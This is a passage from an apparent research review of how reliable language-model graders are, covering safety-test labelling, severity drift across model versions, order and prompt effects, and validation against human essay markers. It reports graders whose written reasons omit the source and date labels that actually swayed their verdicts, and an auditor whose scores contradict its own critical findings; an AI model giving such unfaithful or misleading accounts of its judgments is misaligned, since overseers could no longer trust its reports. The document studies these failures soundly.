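| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B never used the "complied" label, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the responses. Labelling every response "refused" would have given 71.6% agreement, and Llama-3.1-8B's Cohen's kappa was only 0.45. An operator who relied on it would have reported that the tested model never complied, whereas the reference grader put the compliance rate at 14.2%.

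When graders missed the "complied" label, they mostly chose the next one on the scale, "evasive". Of the 128 responses that the reference labelled "complied", Llama-3.1-8B called 96 evasive and 32 refused. The three smallest graders also underused "complied" on the first model's responses, as did Mistral-7B, a small grader that Bin Safi added later. The larger graders didn't drop the label in this way, but their use of it didn't always increase with size, as gpt-oss-20b used it slightly more often than gpt-oss-120b.

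The count of zero is unlikely to mean that the tested model hardly ever complied and the other graders were too quick to say it had. All eight graders read identical responses under the same rubric, and human annotators found more compliance than the reference did (28.2% compared with 14.9% on the same sample). The human evidence is limited, because the sample was small and the annotators had six labels instead of four. They also agreed with the reference on fewer than half of the responses it had labeled evasive, so the line between evasion and compliance is uncertain. That uncertainty can't easily account for a count of zero.

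Bin Safi suggests that small graders respond to the style of an answer, which would be a shortcut because the rubric requires graders to judge substance over form. The rubric associates evasion with fiction, disclaimers and educational overviews, but a story can contain harmful instructions too. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both failed to label any of the 41 compliant responses to requests framed as fiction as "complied". The experiment doesn't establish that style caused these errors, because Bin Safi didn't vary the grading prompt. The small graders also had to answer with a single word, and might do better if they reasoned first.

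### Checking label frequencies

When several graders have labelled the same responses, a program can look for missing labels without any human labels. Bin Safi's check works as follows:

1. Exclude any comparison grader that agrees with the reference no more often than a grader that always picks the reference's most common label.
2. For each label, find the second-highest count among the remaining graders.
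3. Flag any grader that used the label at most a third as often.

In the table above, the second-highest count for "complied" is 164, and a third of that is about 55. The check therefore flags the graders with 0, 8 and 51 uses but not Llama-3.3-70B, which used it 67 times.

Using the second-highest count prevents a single grader that overuses a label from setting the standard. On the first tested model's responses, an additional 7B grader used the "complied" label 435 times, which would have made Llama-3.3-70B's 110 uses look suspiciously few. The first step would also have excluded the 7B grader, because it agreed with the reference on only 40.7% of the responses.

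The check can't find a problem that all the graders share, or wrong labels that leave the counts unchanged. It also skips a label unless another grader gives it to at least 10% of the responses. In a test on a third model, no grader used "complied" for more than 8.6% of the responses, so the check skipped that label. But the three small graders gave it to only 2, 5 and 10 of the 41 responses that the reference labelled compliant. Skipping rare labels is a serious limitation for safety tests, which often look for rare behaviour.

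An operator with only one grader can still check how often it uses each label. If the grader labels 180 responses evasive and none complied, reading a sample of the evasive ones would soon show whether any of them should have been labeled complied.

### Serious findings with mild scores

A grader may use every label and still give a score that doesn't follow from its own findings. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor of research packages. Each package is a structured folder with a project's claims, experiments, results and abandoned approaches. The auditor lists the faults it finds, rates their severity and scores the package from 1 to 5 on six scales.

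Liu and colleagues planted five faults in each of 23 packages. One was a claim in favour of an approach that the package's own records listed as a dead end. The auditor found this fault in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. The rubric calls for a 1 on the relevant scale when the records contradict the claims, and a 2 when they are boilerplate. The auditor gave all 22 of those packages a 3 or a 4, so anyone who read only the scores would have missed the problem.

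The auditor might have treated the contradiction as one flaw in an otherwise good set of records. That would be reasonable under some rubrics, but not under one that assigns the lowest score to a contradiction. The auditor may also generally give scores near the middle of the scale. The finding could still have lowered the scores, since a 4 might have been a 5 without the planted contradiction. Auditing the same packages before and after adding the contradiction would show whether it did.

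Liu and colleagues suggest computing the scores from the list of findings. This would remove the mismatch, but the scores would then depend entirely on how complete and accurate the list is. The auditor found 95 of the 115 planted faults. Most of the ones it missed were experiments that claimed to support a claim that didn't exist, of which it found only 5 of 23. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the auditor starting from the claims, so that it never reaches an experiment that no claim leads to. The auditor had the whole folder but still left part of it unchecked, much as unopened files went unchecked in OverclaimBench.

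A simple program could have found all of these experiments by checking whether each reference points to an existing claim. The project already used such a program to validate packages before planting the faults. For mechanical checks, a program is cheaper than a model and doesn't skip items.

The detection rates may also be somewhat too high, because Liu and colleagues counted a planted fault as found if the auditor criticised the same claim or experiment, even under the wrong heading. Every package in the test had faults, so the test couldn't measure how often the auditor would criticise a sound one.

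### Labels that change the verdict but not the stated reasons

Operators often read a grader's explanations to check whether it judged the right things. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) showed that this check can fail. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and give a brief reason. A sentence in the prompt labeled each text with a source, such as a human expert or an unknown author, or with a date, 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

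GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points in the same test. In a test of source labels, Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% of the time after the swap. The graders never mentioned the labels in their reasons in any condition, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

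These are net changes, so a shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. A shift that large is unlikely to be chance, since it would be three standard errors from zero even if every verdict had changed. A shift of 4 points could be chance, since four changes would all go the same way by chance about one time in eight. But all 17 swaps favoured the newer text or the more trusted source, which suggests that many of the smaller shifts were real too.

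The texts stayed the same, so their quality can't explain the shifts. The design doesn't rule out that the graders used the labels as evidence. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and a grader that can't verify an answer has some reason to trust an expert. The prompt listed correctness and clarity as criteria and included no instruction to ignore the labels. This explanation is weaker for the stories, because a human byline is little evidence of a story's quality.

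Graders that used the labels should have mentioned them in their reasons, even if the use was defensible. But the required reply put the choice before the reason, so the graders explained their choices after making them. A grader that reasons first might mention the labels more often, but this experiment can't show whether it would. Both models are also old now.

An operator can avoid the problem by removing authors, dates and model names before grading. If the grader needs some of this information, the operator can swap it between items and regrade them to see how much it affects the verdicts.

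## Repeated runs and fixed test sets

Grading the same items repeatedly can separate several kinds of error. If an operator sends an identical prompt twice, any difference between the verdicts is noise. If the operator rewords the prompt or reorders the options, the difference also includes the effect of that change. Giving the same items to several graders shows which are stricter, and regrading them after an update shows whether the new version grades differently.

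### Noise between calls

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The noise was concentrated in a few questions. About three in ten questions got the same verdict every time, while 8 of the 29 had more than 20% of their verdicts differ from the most common one.

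Yagubyan reads the average as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but two runs disagree more often than that. If a question gets its less common verdict 13.6% of the time, two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or 23.5%. The answers were deliberately hard to tell apart, and the graders scored them 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so noise would probably be lower for answers that differ clearly in quality.

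The order of the two answers also varied at random, so the calls weren't fully identical. A grader that always picked the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly, even without any noise. Yagubyan repeated the test at temperature zero, which turns off deliberate randomness in word choice. The minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to rounding and similar effects in the provider's systems. If the answer order still varied, it could explain that disagreement equally well, including one question on which the verdicts split evenly.

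In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open-weight graders three times with the same prompts and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B when they judged whether a summary was consistent with its article. It was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively, when they judged which of two chatbot conversations was better. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of these comparisons.

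Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points over an average single run. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable, but accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below an average run. These differences are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance.

### Order and wording

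Reversing the order of the two answers is more informative than repeating the call. A grader that prefers a different answer after the reversal must be wrong in one of the two orders, so the test gives a minimum error rate without human labels. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran this test on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead graders. The reversal changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the verdicts from four MiniMax models. A 14.7% change rate means that at least 7% of the verdicts across both orders are wrong.

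Yagubyan tested the effect of wording by comparing two prompts with the same meaning, using ten questions, two graders and 20 trials per prompt. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and grader. Some of these changes may be noise, because the most common verdict on an evenly split question can change between two sets of 20 trials with the same prompt. The study did not include a same-prompt comparison to show how often this happens.

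Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test a prompt's stability with only tiny edits, such as a typo, a line break or a synonym. They treat a substantially reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation, even if the original prompt was validated.

### Severity in the essay audit

A grader can be stable and still be much stricter than others. Sunkavalli tested the halo effect as a small addition to a large audit of such differences in strictness. For the main audit, twelve graders from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The whole audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

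Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. However, the only record of when they were fixed is in Sunkavalli's files, so nobody else can confirm the timing.

Every grader scored every Portuguese essay, so a low average can't come from receiving weaker essays. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Grader | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
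|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the strictest grader differed by 219 points on the same essays, although their scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. An operator who selected for the highest correlation would choose Claude Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points too low on average.

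The judgment that scores were "too low" depends on the human scores, which came from websites where students submit practice essays. There is no record of who marked those essays. The 219-point gap compares the graders with one another, so it doesn't depend on the human scores.

Two trained markers scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by at most 1.0% of the scale. Among the eleven language-model graders, the strictest and most lenient differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven graders will spread more widely than two, but after allowing for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers'.

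Setting the temperature to zero moved no grader's average by more than 9 points, so random sampling doesn't explain the graders' differences in severity. The rubric's wording mattered more. After Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, about 95% of grader pairs kept the same order of severity, but only 78% did after a rewording of the English one. Asking for a single overall score instead of five sub-scores also shifted severity, by different amounts and in different directions for different graders. An operator therefore has to measure severity with the rubric they will use.

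### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards usually can't have every marker read every essay. If a marker's average is low, the marker may be strict or may have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, on which Sunkavalli's halo measure also rests, separates these explanations by estimating essay quality and marker severity together. Sunkavalli applied it to the graders in this form:

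log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − α_j − δ_d − ρ_r − τ_k

P_k is the probability that grader j gives essay n level k for skill d in run r, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the level below. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of the skill and ρ the severity of the run. τ_k is the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below. The odds of the higher level rise with essay quality and fall with grader severity.

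Severity was −0.38 for Llama 3.3 and 2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference of 2.72 means Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring levels are about 15 times Sonnet's (e^2.72). If Llama chose the higher level 80% of the time, Sonnet would choose it 21% of the time for the same essay and skill.

The model didn't fit these data well, partly because of the halo effect, so Sunkavalli uses it only as a description. The model matters little here because each grader scored every essay, and simple averages put the graders in the same order as the model does.

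The model also assumes that a grader is equally severe with all essays. On the Portuguese essays, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, since some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a person marked them too harshly.

Sunkavalli avoided that problem on the English essays by sorting them by one marker's scores and comparing the graders' scores with the other marker's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Where the pattern holds, adding a constant to every score would correct the average, but the scores would still favour weak writers over strong ones.

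### Why averaging leaves bias

Noise between repeated calls accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Differences in severity between graders accounted for 16.7%, and another 14.3% came from how those differences varied from essay to essay. Averaging repeated calls to one grader reduces only the noise between calls. Much of that noise was avoidable, since running the graders at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of it, depending on the grader.

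Suppose an essay deserves 640 points and the pass mark is 600. A grader gives it 580 on average, with a standard deviation of 40 between calls. If b is the bias (here −60), σ the standard deviation and k the number of calls averaged, then

expected squared error = b² + σ²/k.

The table takes the square root as the typical error and assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Calls averaged | Noise | Bias | Typical error | Chance of wrongly failing |
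|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −60 | 72 | 69% |
| 4 | 20 | −60 | 63 | 84% |
| 16 | 10 | −60 | 61 | 98% |

Averaging sixteen calls cuts the noise by three quarters but the typical error by only about a sixth. It also makes the essay more likely to fail when it should pass, because the noise in a single call sometimes raises the score above the pass mark.

Majority votes also measure a grader's consistency rather than its accuracy. In Yagubyan's study, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took a majority vote of three calls, and 95% took eleven. For the noisier half of the questions, 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Yagubyan counts departures from the 50-call majority as incorrect, but that majority only shows what the grader usually prefers.

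Yang and colleagues compared votes with correct labels instead. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. They also estimated the correlation between errors on the same item across calls, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the grader is either always right or always wrong on a given item. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models, so extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes. The larger gains from voting in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study suggest their graders' errors varied more from run to run.

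### New versions and anchor sets

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores changed in all five by more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points (13% of the scale) lower than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick scored them 71 points lower than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored them 19 points lower than Opus 4.5.

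A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its results fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. These differences are between models with different names, all accessed through one platform, so they don't show that a provider changed a model while keeping its name. An operator could test for that in the same way. Operators can't always keep an old version, since the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account during the study.

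Agreement with human scores also changed measurably in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity and leave agreement about the same. When Yang and colleagues tested successive MiniMax releases on choosing the better of two answers, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points. But pairwise tests can't detect a change in severity, since a grader that becomes stricter with both answers by the same amount still prefers the same one.

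An anchor set is a fixed set of items that the operator regrades to detect such changes. The old and new versions score the same essays, so differences in essay quality cancel out and the operator doesn't need human scores. Sunkavalli simulated this by drawing small sets from the audit data and averaging three calls per essay. With 20 essays, the test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time.

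Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. The standard deviation of the score change across essays was 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of models. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average change would be at least 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift would be less than two standard errors. The number of essays an operator needs in a test set depends on the smallest shift that would matter.

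If the anchor essays have human scores, the operator can also correct the grader's severity. The simplest method takes the average difference between the grader's scores and the human scores on those essays and subtracts it from every new score. This reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Also adjusting the spread of the scores reduced it to 154, although the difference between the two methods is within the uncertainty. Thirty to 100 anchor essays therefore provide most of the improvement possible with this kind of correction, but most of the error remains.

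The correction matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter. On average, correcting Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately removed the false 133-point decline, and the remaining difference was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Sunkavalli added all the anchor-set tests after the preregistered analysis.

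### Cycles in pairwise preferences

Anchor sets measure a grader's errors on average. When a grader compares items in pairs, contradictions among its verdicts can point to particular items it handles badly. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the verdicts form a cycle that no ranking can fit, so at least one must be wrong if the items have a true order.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four graders compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and a group is a cycle if the grader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups were cycles, but a third to a half of the articles had at least one. For fluency, the share of articles with a cycle reached 67% with Llama 3.1 70B.

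Gupta and Kumar argue that the low overall rate of cycles hides a minority of articles that the graders judge unreliably. Part of the contrast between the overall rate and the share of articles affected arises because each article has many groups, any of which could be a cycle. If 1% of groups were cycles, scattered at random, about 43% of the articles would have at least one. On coherence, Llama's cycles look about as scattered as that, but Mistral Small's were much more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, randomly scattered cycles would affect about 90% of the articles, but only half had any. One article had 17 cycles, or 30% of its groups, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

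A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but many cycles on the same article are a good reason to have a person check it. Cycles are more likely when the summaries are almost equally good, and then the wrong verdicts may not matter much.

### Conformal prediction sets

For scores on a scale, conformal prediction replaces the grader's single score with a set of scores that should include the human one. The method requires items with human scores, and it works as follows:

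1. For each of n calibration items, compute the absolute difference between the grader's score and the human score.
2. Sort the differences and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the share of sets that should contain the human score. Call this difference q.
3. For a new item, include every possible score within q of the grader's score.

With 99 calibration items and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest difference. If q is 1, a score of 3 becomes the set 2, 3 and 4. If q is 2, the set covers the whole scale from 1 to 5, which doesn't help the operator.

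Gupta and Kumar applied this to the same summaries and graders. With a target of 90%, the sets contained on average about 3.0 of the five possible scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for both fluency and consistency with the article. For fluency and consistency, a grader's score gave almost no information about the human score. Wide sets can also come from a consistent bias rather than noise. If a grader always scored exactly two points too low, q would be 2 and the sets would be wide, even though adding two points would correct every score.

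Gupta and Kumar propose using set width to flag individual verdicts that may be unreliable. The correlation between set width and actual error was 0.58 across all criteria and graders but only −0.01 to 0.34 within a single criterion, so much of the overall correlation reflects differences between criteria.

Width reveals little about individual summaries because q is the same for every item in a calibration, so the width depends only on the grader's score. If q is 2, a score of 3 always gives five possible scores and a score of 5 always gives three. Different graders tended to produce wide sets for the same summaries, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that those summaries are hard to judge, but the graders may simply have given them similar scores. To identify doubtful verdicts, the method needs a measure of uncertainty for each item. *SCOPE* (2026) uses one to decide which pairwise verdicts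 to accept, and with a small Qwen grader it accepted up to 2.4 times as many as simpler methods at the same target error rate.

Coverage here means the share of prediction sets that contain the human score, not how much an agent has read. The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new items are exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from the same pool. A new version of the grader, a revised rubric or a different group of students can break this assumption. For instance, a 133-point shift in severity between grader versions would invalidate sets calibrated on the old version.

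Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all items and calibration samples. For example, sets with 90% coverage overall could contain the human score for 99% of the easier four fifths of the items but only 54% of the hardest fifth. The guarantee also refers to the score the human markers gave, which may be wrong.

### Consistently wrong graders

A grader that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict on every rerun and in either order. Its preferences don't drift, and they never form a cycle if the answers differ in length. But it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better, and repeated runs can't reveal this because it makes the same mistake each time.

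Using several different graders helps only if they don't make the same mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) includes a comparison in which the graders unanimously chose one chatbot answer although the human label favoured the other. Ba and colleagues developed a risk score that needs no labels. It combines the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between individual graders and the rest of the panel, and, where the data allow, the estimated effect of changes such as reversing the order of the answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong for 27% of items. It was still wrong for about 15% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

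## Comparisons with human markers

An operator needs verdicts from another source, usually people, to find the mistakes that a grader repeats on every run. Comparing a grader with people is hard because people also disagree with one another and the result holds only for the conditions tested.

### A validation step by step

The operator first draws a random sample of the items the grader will handle in daily use. Such a sample may contain few of the cases that matter most. If 10% of items are faulty, a sample of 200 includes about 20 faulty ones. If the grader catches 18 of these, the 95% interval for its true positive rate (the share of faulty items it catches) is 70% to 97%. The operator can add more faulty or borderline items, but has to draw them by a known rule so that the results can be weighted to match the mix found in daily use.

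At least two people should grade every item independently, using the same rubric as the model and without seeing each other's marks or the model's verdicts. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a research project led from Cambridge, warns that people under work pressure may defer to an AI mark. That would raise the measured agreement without making the model a better grader. If the model receives truncated text, the people should still read the full text, or their labels may share the model's errors.

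When two markers disagree, they can discuss the item or ask a third person to decide. The operator should also keep the original marks, because the settled marks don't show how often the markers disagreed. The operator should then compare the language-model grader with each marker, and the two markers with each other, on the same items and with the same measure.

The operator should calculate the true positive and true negative rates separately, because errors can cancel in an overall figure, and do the same for each criterion if the grader reports results by criterion. If the grader gives marks, it helps to count wrong passes and wrong fails among the items close to the pass mark, where an error of three points can change the outcome.

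An operator who tries several prompts also needs to run the final test on items that weren't used to choose among them, because the prompt that does best on one sample may have done so partly by luck. OpRaise used a fifth of its essays to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then reported results for all the essays, including that fifth, so its figures may be slightly too favourable.

### Matching production conditions

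A validation tests a whole procedure, so the operator has to use the same prompt, batch size, truncation rule and model version as in production. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, show how much can depend on one of these details. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from Cardiff University on seven criteria. There were four conditions:

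- A: the model received one essay and the rubric.
- B: it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, so earlier essays and marks stayed in its context.
- C: it also received examples of human marks.
- D: it received human marks together with the markers' feedback.

The human marks averaged 66.1. In condition A, GPT-4o's average was 1.2 points higher, which could be chance, and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 points lower. In condition B, their averages were 7.1 and 7.3 points higher, and in C and D they were about 2 to 5 points higher. A university that validated GPT-5.1 on single essays and then used it to mark a whole class in one chat would expect slightly harsh marks but get very generous ones. Every condition used the same order of essays, and Kay and colleagues didn't analyse its effect, so it is unclear whether marks drifted upwards as the chat grew or were high from the start.

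The prompt can matter even more. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each submission out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The default prompt told the model to be "strict but fair". When the researchers replaced that line with a harsher preamble, of the kind an instructor might write, 14 of 17 open-weight models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of those gave almost every student zero.

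The higher error came from two instructions, one to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and the other to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". The harsh tone had little effect, since changing only the adjective in the preamble moved the error by about one or two points. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the model's explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions it scored zero.

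The graders' error depended on the prompt, which a test with a single prompt would have missed. GLM-4-32B's average error was as low as 2.68 points with a neutral prompt, almost the same as the gap between the human markers, but 9.66 with the strict preamble. The strongest closed models were less sensitive to the prompt, but GPT-5.5's error still rose from 2.43, slightly below the human gap, to 4.43, well above it.

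On a second exam, taken by 1,038 students in machine learning, the same preamble made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. Most models had marked this exam too generously with the neutral prompt, so the added severity cancelled part of their error. Both exams came from one university, but they show that a prompt can seem to improve grading on one exam and fail on another.

Leaving out the two instructions prevented the collapse, and so did fine-tuning on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams. After fine-tuning, none of the harsh preambles raised the average error of five small open models by more than 0.32 points on students held out from training.

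The other conditions need to match for similar reasons. Xie and Alanwar showed this with new batches, Pall with character caps and Sunkavalli with model updates. When any of these conditions changes, the operator can reuse the human marks and pay only for new calls to the grader.

### What each measure hides

Raw agreement depends on which comparisons are counted. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 84.8% of comparisons, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.49. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for this gap, can't account for all of it, because at the paper's chance level of about one third, 84.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa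 apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.49 implies about 66% agreement over all comparisons.

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) counts differences in severity as disagreement. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items themselves. For single raters and absolute agreement,

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error).

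V_items is the variance between items, V_raters is the variance from differences in raters' severity, and V_error is the remaining variance. Suppose a grader gives every essay exactly 15 points less than a human marker does. If the essays' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, V_items is 100. The constant gap makes V_raters 112.5 and leaves V_error at 0, so the ICC is 100 / (100 + 112.5), or 0.47.

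The ICC has its own weakness because it depends on how varied the items are. If the essays had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the same grader would get an ICC of 0.78 with the same 15-point error. Averaging over raters also raises the ICC. If single raters have an ICC of 0.5, the average of 12 of them has an ICC of 0.92, so readers need to know whether a study reports the single-rater or the averaged ICC.

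Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC to test whether the grading scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average human score and the average model score agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Precision doesn't explain this, because raters could use fractions on every scale and agreement wasn't lowest on the 0–100 scale, which was the finest.

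The study shows that agreement between people and models on one scale may not hold on another, even when each group agrees well internally. It doesn't show whose scoring shifted, because both groups changed scales. It also doesn't justify a general rule in favour of 0–5, since the best scale differed between benchmarks and each benchmark supplied only 25 of the items.

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, so failing an excellent essay counts the same as placing it one grade too low. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure for essays, weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades. Neither version of kappa shows whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient, and neither does average absolute error. On the computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite had similar average absolute errors with a lenient and a strict preamble, but its marks were on average 4.0 points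 too high with the lenient one and 5.4 too low with the strict one. An operator should therefore report the average signed error as well.

### JUDGE-BENCH and OpRaise

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It tests 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-judged items. Newer models have superseded all 11, so the scores are weak evidence about current graders, but the variation between tasks is still useful. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results. The upper bound is the average agreement between one person's judgements and everyone's combined judgements.

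| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (factual consistency) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat (dialogue) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 (chatbot safety) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| WMT 2020 English–German (translation) | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Recipe generation | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Bavaresco and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost matched people on factual consistency, but on chatbot safety it agreed with them less often than chance would predict. The researchers replaced unusable replies with random labels, which can pull kappa towards zero but doesn't explain a negative kappa. An operator couldn't use an average over these tasks to predict how GPT-4o would do on a new one. Norman and colleagues found similar instability with newer models. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on a benchmark of answers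 that are objectively right or wrong.

On the tasks with scores, all 11 models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts, like models, may rely more on surface features than experts do, though they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly judged different datasets, so task difficulty may also have contributed. Still, an operator who wants to replace experts shouldn't validate the grader against crowd workers.

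OpRaise tested more recent models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) on longer work. The 761 essays came from 125 psychology students at three UK universities and already had formal marks. The table shows the results for the three models' combined marks. A band is a degree class, such as a First or an Upper Second.

| University | Essays | Same band | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
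|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

According to the report's summary, band agreement ranged from 35% to 65%. The average implied by the table, weighted by the number of essays, is about 44%. Cambridge and Nottingham had the same average difference in marks but different band agreement, which also depends on how many marks lie near a boundary, where a one-mark difference can change the band. Marks that differ by nine can still fall in the same band.

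The models agreed with one another far more than with human markers. The weighted kappa for each pair of models was above 0.74, and repeated marks from the same model were almost identical. High agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they mark as people do. The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, but these features had almost no relation to the human marks.

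The models' marks were closer to the middle than the human marks. Every model gave several points less than people did to an essay that people marked at 75, and several points more to one they marked at 50. The models' marks had 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Kay and colleagues found an even stronger effect. Their statistical model predicts that a language model will give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80.

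Some of this narrowing would occur even with a perfect grader, because errors in human marks add to their spread. If 60% of the variance in human marks reflected the quality of the essays and the rest were error, a perfect grader's marks would have only √0.6, or 77%, of the human spread. Human error could therefore explain a figure of 82%, but it could explain 47% only if quality accounted for just 22% of the variance. The Cardiff researchers also chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and each essay had only one marker. Some of the extreme marks were probably errors, which makes the models look worse at both ends of the range.

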